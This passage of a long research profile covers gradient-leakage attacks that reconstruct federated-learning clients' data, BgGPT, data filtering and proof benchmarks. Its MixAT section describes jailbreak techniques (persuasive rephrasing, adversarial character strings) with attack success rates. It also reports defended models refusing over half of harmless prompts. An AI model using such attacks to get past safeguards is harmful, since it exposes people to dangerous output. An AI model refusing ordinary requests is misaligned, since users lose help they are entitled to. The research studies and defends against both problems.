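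DAGER must then order the tokens. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attack can therefore extend a correct beginning with each possible next token and keep the extension that fits the second layer's gradient. In an encoder such as BERT, every position depends on the whole sequence, so the attack can't check one token at a time and the search soon becomes too large.

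On batches of eight film reviews sent through GPT-2, DAGER scored 100 for recovering individual words, while LAMP scored 6.8. With Llama 2, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, DAGER scored at least 98 on batches of 128 from all three sentence collections. With GPT-2, whose vectors are shorter, its score on batches of 128 fell to 30 for short CoLA sentences and to zero for the reviews. On BERT, DAGER scored 37 for batches of eight reviews, compared with 27 for LAMP.

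*GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov et al., 2025), which Dimitrov co-authored, extended the method to graphs, such as molecules described as atoms and bonds. GRAIN tests which atoms fit the gradient, then which small neighbourhoods of atoms fit, and joins those that do until it has a whole molecule that produces the client's gradient. At best, it recovered 75% or 80% of graphs exactly (the paper gives both figures). It requires that features take a limited set of values and that the number of nodes in the graph be smaller than the length of the network's vectors.

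### Noise and TIGER

DAGER either accepts or rejects each token, so a small disturbance to the gradient can make it reject every correct one. In June 2026, *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026), which Dimitrov co-authored, replaced this decision with a gradual search. TIGER starts from a random but plausible vector and moves it closer to the space revealed by the gradient, adding up the distances over 15 layers. It does this from 500 starting points, keeps the best result and looks up the nearest real token. It works through each sequence token by token for decoders, but for encoders it adjusts the whole batch at once, with a second term that penalises solutions in which several sequences become the same.

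The main decoder test used Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on sequences of 16 tokens. The table shows how well each attack recovered individual tokens, out of 100, at each level of Gaussian noise the client added. Noise levels are standard deviations, and each score is an average over ten batches. DAGER scored zero at every noise level tested.

| Sequences per batch | DAGER, no noise | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, 0.00001 | TIGER, 0.0001 | TIGER, 0.001 |
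|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

In a separate fine-tuning test, the model's accuracy barely fell until the noise exceeded 0.01. A client could therefore add more noise than any of these levels with little loss of accuracy. Judging by the table, this would probably help considerably for batches of more than one sequence.

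Storing the gradients in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit number format, lowered TIGER's score from 99.1 to 94.5 and DAGER's to zero. Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 for DAGER with 16-bit Llama models, so DAGER's failure here may depend on the model or the exact format.

On an encoder with batches of 16 sequences, TIGER scored 60.3 without noise, compared with 23.3 for LAMP. The smallest amount of noise tested lowered TIGER's score to 22.3, about the same as LAMP's.

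### The thesis and the dispute over practical risk

Dimitrov's thesis, *Testing Federated Learning Privacy Through Gradient Leakage Attacks*, covers three attacks: LAMP, SPEAR, and the attack on federated averaging. The committee consisted of Vechev, Jonas Geiping, Nikola Konstantinov and Matthew Blaschko. Geiping led the work on Inverting Gradients, Konstantinov co-wrote the federated averaging paper, and Blaschko had co-written a paper on an earlier attack that reconstructs single examples exactly.

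In his thesis, Dimitrov claims to establish "a much more precise upper bound" on the protection that federated learning gives. A successful attack sets such a bound, since a client can't have more privacy in a given setting than the best known attack leaves, but a failed attack proves much less because a better one may follow. Dimitrov also claims that the attacks pose a realistic threat. Whether they do depends on how closely the tested settings resemble deployed systems.

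Researchers had raised doubts about this before the thesis. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), Huang, Gupta and colleagues found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. They also found that clients could defend against the best attacks of the time with little loss of accuracy.

Two surveys of the field at USENIX Security 2025, both titled *SoK*, differ in emphasis. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested attacks under practical conditions and called them "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They argued that the attacks work poorly under realistic local training, depend heavily on the model, and fail when clients apply simple processing to their gradients. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) described gradient leakage as one of the most critical threats to federated learning.

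Dimitrov's papers answer some of these objections. SPEAR handles local training well because the same neurons tend to stay inactive from one step to the next. It still recovered 90% of batches after 50 passes over the same 20 images. SPEAR++ produced good, though not always exact, reconstructions for 92% of clients that each held 150 images and took 75 local steps. TIGER shows that slight noise or lower precision does not reliably protect decoders, and Kalikman and colleagues argue that the failure of earlier attacks may have led people to underestimate the risk. But SPEAR and SPEAR++ still need a suitable linear layer, and the TIGER tests used single gradients, mostly from small batches of short text.

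Independent work has also extended the range of batch sizes. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, start from neurons that respond to only one example, as in the hospital calculation above. Their attack recovers that example and subtracts its contribution from the gradient. Some neurons that responded to two examples then have only one left, so the attack can continue. From a single gradient of an honestly trained network, it recovered 94 to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images. This is strong evidence that large batches alone don't protect a client. It doesn't answer the objection about local training, or the one about models, since the network must begin with a fully connected ReLU layer.

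### Which settings remain protected

The most practical protection is probably secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates. Dimitrov and colleagues recommended it in the SPEAR paper because the sum acts like the gradient of one very large batch. It needs many clients, since attacks can now reconstruct batches of 100 or more for some networks. A server can also store old updates and attack them again when methods improve.

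Long texts give some protection too. DAGER and TIGER stop working once the number of tokens in a batch roughly equals the length of each vector. For Llama 2, 16 passages of 256 tokens reach that point. For photographs, a convolutional network exposes much less to SPEAR than a fully connected one, although approximate attacks remain possible. These protections may not hold against a malicious server. *ARES* (2026) presents an attack by such a server that works on large batches without changing the model's architecture.

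Differential privacy is the only defense with a proof that also covers future attacks. SPEAR withstood noise about as large as a typical gradient entry, with reconstructions of about 29 decibels, roughly what Inverting Gradients achieved without noise. Limiting the size of each example's gradient made no difference, because this rescales a column of *D* and leaves the inputs in *X* unchanged. But a useful guarantee normally requires noise comparable to the most that one example can contribute, which is at least hundreds of times more than these tests used, so a client with a strong guarantee would still be protected. The noise in TIGER's and TabLeak's tests came with no formal guarantee.

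## Work at INSAIT in Sofia: language models, robustness and mathematics

Dimitrov was already working with INSAIT while he finished his doctorate in Zurich. The institute, part of Sofia University, specialises in computer science and artificial intelligence. The Bulgarian government founded it in February 2021 in partnership with ETH and EPFL, another Swiss technical university, and it opened in April 2022. Vechev is the closest link between Sofia and Zurich because he leads his laboratory at ETH and is also INSAIT's scientific director and the chair of its supervisory board.

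Dimitrov's INSAIT page gives no starting date, but the affiliations on his papers narrow it down. The malicious-server paper of 2024 and a paper on the language model BgGPT from that December both list him at ETH Zurich and INSAIT. His 2026 papers on mathematics list only INSAIT. He is a postdoctoral researcher in AI security there, and Vechev is still his adviser. His public positions on AI risk are those in his papers.

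### BgGPT

Most large language models learn mainly from English text. They often understand Bulgarian, but they write it less well, sometimes answer in English, and do worse at mathematics when the question is in Bulgarian. Further training on Bulgarian text helps, but it can erase some of what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

*BgGPT 1.0* (Alexandrov, Raychev et al., 2024), on which Dimitrov is third author, adapts the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's open Gemma 2 model to Bulgarian. The researchers used more than 100 billion tokens of Bulgarian and English text and a method called Branch-and-Merge. They divided the text into eight parts, alternating between mostly Bulgarian ones and ones with somewhat more English. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different part, and then blended the copies' parameters. The blend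 usually stays closer to the original model than either copy does, so it loses less of what the original had learned.

In the first round of training on the larger model, one copy averaged 62.4 out of 100 on ten Bulgarian tests and 74.2 on the English versions, and the other averaged 60.6 and 73.4. Their blend scored 62.5 and 74.8, higher in both languages than either copy or the original model, which scored 61.0 and 74.5.

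The researchers later blended in Google's chat version of Gemma 2. Google had not released the conversations it used to train this version to follow instructions, but blending let the researchers add those skills without the data. At one stage, blending raised the Bulgarian average from 62.0 to 64.0 and the English average from 73.3 to 76.0.

The last step was training on example conversations, including about 140,000 questions from consenting users of INSAIT's chat service. Earlier BgGPT models had learned mostly from translated instructions, and their poems often paired Bulgarian words that rhyme only in English translation. To address this, the team added exercises made from a rhyming dictionary, songs and poems.

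| Model | Parameters | Bulgarian average | English average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (chat version) | 9 billion | 55.4 | 70.9 |
| BgGPT | 9 billion | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 2 (chat version) | 27 billion | 60.5 | 75.1 |
| BgGPT | 27 billion | 64.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 61.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 58.3 | 77.5 |

BgGPT beat much larger models in Bulgarian, and its average score in English did not drop. The gains were uneven. The larger BgGPT scored higher than Google's chat version on the easier set of science questions in Bulgarian (78.1 against 63.4), but lower on school mathematics problems (77.3 against 81.0).

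Alexandrov and his colleagues also turned Bulgarian school exams into 8,828 open-ended questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the answers on the Bulgarian scale, from 2 to 6. The larger BgGPT averaged 5.41, compared with 5.36 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 5.58 for GPT-4o. These scores are weaker evidence, because GPT-4o also marked its own answers and may have missed some bad Bulgarian. In March 2026, INSAIT announced BgGPT 3.0, which also handles images and speech.

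In late 2026, INSAIT's use of public money became a national dispute. In Mediapool's *Скъпият мит INSAIT* (2026), Dobroslav Dimitrov, an IT industry representative (not the researcher), criticised the institute's lack of transparency and raised questions about companies abroad and national security. Sofia prosecutors then decided to look into the institute, according to Mediapool's *Софийска градска прокуратура ще направи проверка на INSAIT* (2026). The government said it would put a representative on the supervisory board, and INSAIT is to start publishing its accounts, according to Mediapool's *Държавата вкарва свой представител в INSAIT* (2026). INSAIT replied in Mediapool's *Колко струва INSAIT и какво получава България* (2026) that it had received €28.56 million from the state in five years, not the 160 million leva (about €82 million) that critics cited. The critics' figure is close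 to what the government committed for ten years. INSAIT also cited more than 450,000 downloads of BgGPT, and it alleged that there were gaps in a Bulgarian Academy of Sciences study that, it said, others had used to discredit Bulgarian AI. There is no sign that Dimitar Dimitrov was involved in the dispute.

### Training models to refuse harmful requests

Dimitrov's early work on adversarial examples dealt mostly with images. Chat models are vulnerable to similar attacks. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may comply if an attacker rephrases the request or adds a carefully chosen string of characters.

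The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to refuse. This is slow with real text. One earlier defence, which searches for harmful character strings, needed more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another approach takes less compute and slightly shifts the vectors that represent words inside the model. But most of the shifted vectors don't correspond to any real text, and the trained models remain vulnerable to rephrased requests.

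*MixAT* (2025), which Dimitrov co-authored, combines the two. It first rephrases a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for the most damaging small shift around the rephrased version. For a request *x*, the training attacks come from the set

{*x*′ + δ : *x*′ is a rephrasing of *x*, and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε},

where δ is the shift and ε limits its size. By default, half the training batches start from rephrased requests and half from the originals. The training makes harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, while rewarding normal answers to ordinary questions so that the model stays useful.

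The researchers tested the defence with 40 harmful requests, which they tried directly and with six kinds of attack. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if any of these attempts worked. The table shows the attacker's success rate and the share of harmless requests that each model answered. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of 250 prompts designed to detect models that refuse too much.

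| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, best earlier defence | Attack success, MixAT | Harmless requests answered, no defence | Harmless requests answered, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 52.5% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 75.0% | 15.0% | 99.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 47.2% |

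MixAT resisted attacks better than the earlier defences on all four models, though on Llama 3 the attack success rate was not below 20%, the limit claimed in the abstract. The test used only 40 requests, so each one changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little.

MixAT also led to many unnecessary refusals, with three of the four models refusing more than half of the harmless prompts. Llama 3 with the best earlier defence answered 63.6% of them, so MixAT's extra protection on that model came with more refusals. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

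Training Zephyr with MixAT cost an estimated $11. Adding some of the character-string attacks to the training halved the attack success rate to 7.5% but raised the estimated cost to about $80.

### Filtering data for unknown users

An organisation that publishes a dataset may want to remove bad examples first, but it usually doesn't know which learning methods people will use. Some methods cope well with wrong labels and benefit most from keeping as much data as possible. Others need stricter filtering. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, asked how to choose one filter for a whole set of methods. They look for the filter *F* that minimises

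max over *l* in 𝓛 of *R*(*l*(*F*(*S*)), θ).

Here *S* is the corrupted dataset, 𝓛 is the set of learning methods, and *R* measures how far the result of method *l* is from the truth, θ. The best filter is therefore the one that leaves the worst-off user with the smallest error.

How well this can work depends on the users. Suppose they all want to estimate an average from data in which someone has replaced a few values with absurd ones. The median barely moves, but the mean may move a long way. Minchev and colleagues studied a family of estimators that lie between the two, with a setting δ that is near 0 for methods like the median and large for methods like the mean. They analysed a filter that removes the highest and lowest values. For normally distributed data with standard deviation σ, the worst user's squared error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

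(ε² + 1/*n*)σ² + max δ²,

where ε is the corrupted share and *n* is the number of values. More data shrinks the 1/*n* term but does nothing about the last term, which depends only on the users' methods. The researchers also proved that there are cases where a filter can make the error small for some users but no filter can do so for all of them.

In practice, sharing a filter reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers added 30% label noise to CIFAR-10 and trained eight versions of an image network, which reached between 52% and 62.5% accuracy. They then trained a separate network on the noisy data and removed the examples it fitted worst, since these are often mislabelled. Tailoring the amount of filtering to each version raised accuracy to 67%. Using one filter for all eight instead increased their errors by an average of 2.2% relative to tailored filtering, or about 0.7 percentage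 points.

The loss grew as the methods became more varied, but hardly depended on dataset size. A shared filter therefore makes most sense for large datasets, where having every user clean the data separately would take the most resources.

### What makes a proof good

Dimitrov lists a 2024 workshop paper, *Constraint-Based Synthetic Data Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, which he wrote with Timofey Fedoseev, Gehr and Vechev. Synthetic data is material that a computer generates, rather than problems that people write. His two mathematics papers from 2026, both with Ivo Petrov, are about evaluation.

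Most tests of mathematical ability ask only whether a model's answer or proof is correct. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, introduced ProofRank, which compares correct proofs by their style. It uses 382 competition problems at high-school level and five measures:

- Conciseness: a strong model shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the argument. The measure is the number of words before, divided by the number after.
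- Computational ease: how well the proof avoids long calculations and checking many cases.
- Cognitive simplicity: how easy the ideas and the links between them are to follow.
- Diversity: how many different techniques a model uses in four attempts at the same problem. The score is an entropy, like the one TabLeak used to measure agreement between runs.
- Adaptivity: whether the model can solve the problem with a technique that the user has requested.

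Adaptivity is the only score for which one direction is always better. The authors intend the other scores to help people choose a model that suits them, since an expert may want a short proof while a student may need the missing steps.

Some problems simply need longer proofs than others. ProofRank therefore compares two models on the same problem, and only if both have solved it. It turns the results into ratings *r* such that, apart from a correction for the order in which a judge sees the proofs, model *a* beats model *b* with probability

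1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)/400)).

A lead of 400 points thus means winning about 73% of comparisons. The table gives the ratings of five of the models.

| Model | Problems solved | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
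| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The biggest differences were in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be, partly because it kept restating the goal and the result. Adaptivity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with accuracy, as expected of a measure that requires a correct solution. For the other four measures, the correlation was only between 0.2 and 0.4. Qwen3.5 solved fewer than a third of the problems but tended to find elegant solutions to the ones it solved, especially in geometry.

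Asking a model for a different style of proof may make it less accurate. A mild request for brevity raised the median model's conciseness rating by 634 points and lowered its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. A stronger request raised the rating by 1,114 points and lowered accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. The shortened proofs often left out important steps. Requests for simpler ideas or lighter calculation lowered the median model's accuracy by only about 2 points, though some models lost more than 10.

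Comparing only correct proofs turned out to be essential. When Petrov and colleagues included incorrect ones, the five most accurate models did worse on almost every measure, because a wrong proof can easily be short and simple.

The main weakness is the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that is also one of the models under test. It judges whether proofs are correct and complete and makes most of the style comparisons. On a sample of 200 solutions, its correctness judgments were right 93.5% of the time.

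### Finding related problems

A person or an AI system working on a problem may want to find solved problems that use the same idea, but a search based on wording can easily miss them. "Show that two of any 13 people were born in the same month" has little in common with "show that two of any five points in a square of side 2 are at most √2 apart". Yet both follow from the pigeonhole principle: if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two.

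*SABER-Math* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026), which Dimitrov co-authored, introduces a test of how well search systems find such connections. The team began with 283,000 solved problems from online forums, competitions and an existing collection. Experts could not compare them all, so the team used GPT-OSS-120B to tag each problem with topics from a tree of about 17,100 entries and to summarise its solution in at most 30 words.

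These labels gave two rough signs that problems might be related. The first was a similarity in topic, which counts for more if the topics share a narrow heading such as a particular theorem than if they are both simply geometry. The second was overlap between the summaries, measured as

(words in both summaries) / (words in either summary).

The researchers then chose 1,000 problems as queries, each with 150 candidates, of which 50 were similar only in topic, 50 only in the solution summary, and 50 in both.

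GPT-OSS-120B ranked the candidates by comparing two at a time and picking the one more relevant to the query. Covering every pair would take 11,175 comparisons per query. Georgiev and colleagues instead ran a 20-round tournament, like those used in chess, that matched candidates with similar numbers of wins. This needs only 1,500 comparisons and concentrates them on close cases. The results give each candidate a relevance rating from 0 to 5.

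In the main test, a search system receives only the query problem, without its solution, and ranks the 150 solved candidates. Its score depends on the relevance and order of its top ten, and a perfect list scores 1. Of the 42 systems tested, the best scored 0.741 but took nearly two minutes per query. A smaller system from the same family scored 0.710 in under two seconds. Both had been trained on material that requires reasoning. BM25, a standard method of matching words, scored 0.416, and Approach Zero, a search engine built for mathematics, scored 0.468.

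A good general search system was not always good at mathematics. Microsoft's Harrier 27B had the highest score on a widely used general test but scored only 0.608 on the mathematics test, behind several systems it had beaten on the general one. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.82 across all systems with scores on both, but 0.73 for those released since 2025. The strongest systems also did worse in algebra and calculus than in combinatorics, probably because they handle formulas less well than words.

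A language model supplied both the labels and the final ratings, so the test could have favoured systems that share its preferences. A separate experiment, in which the right answer was known, suggests that it did not. The researchers hid a reworded copy of each query among 71,000 problems and tested whether the systems could find it. The best systems typically ranked the copy second, while BM25 ranked it 436th, and the overall order of the systems was almost the same as in the main test. The results may not carry over to research mathematics, since most of the problems are at school or olympiad level. The main test also does not show how well a system would search the whole collection, because it starts from 150 candidates already picked by the researchers.
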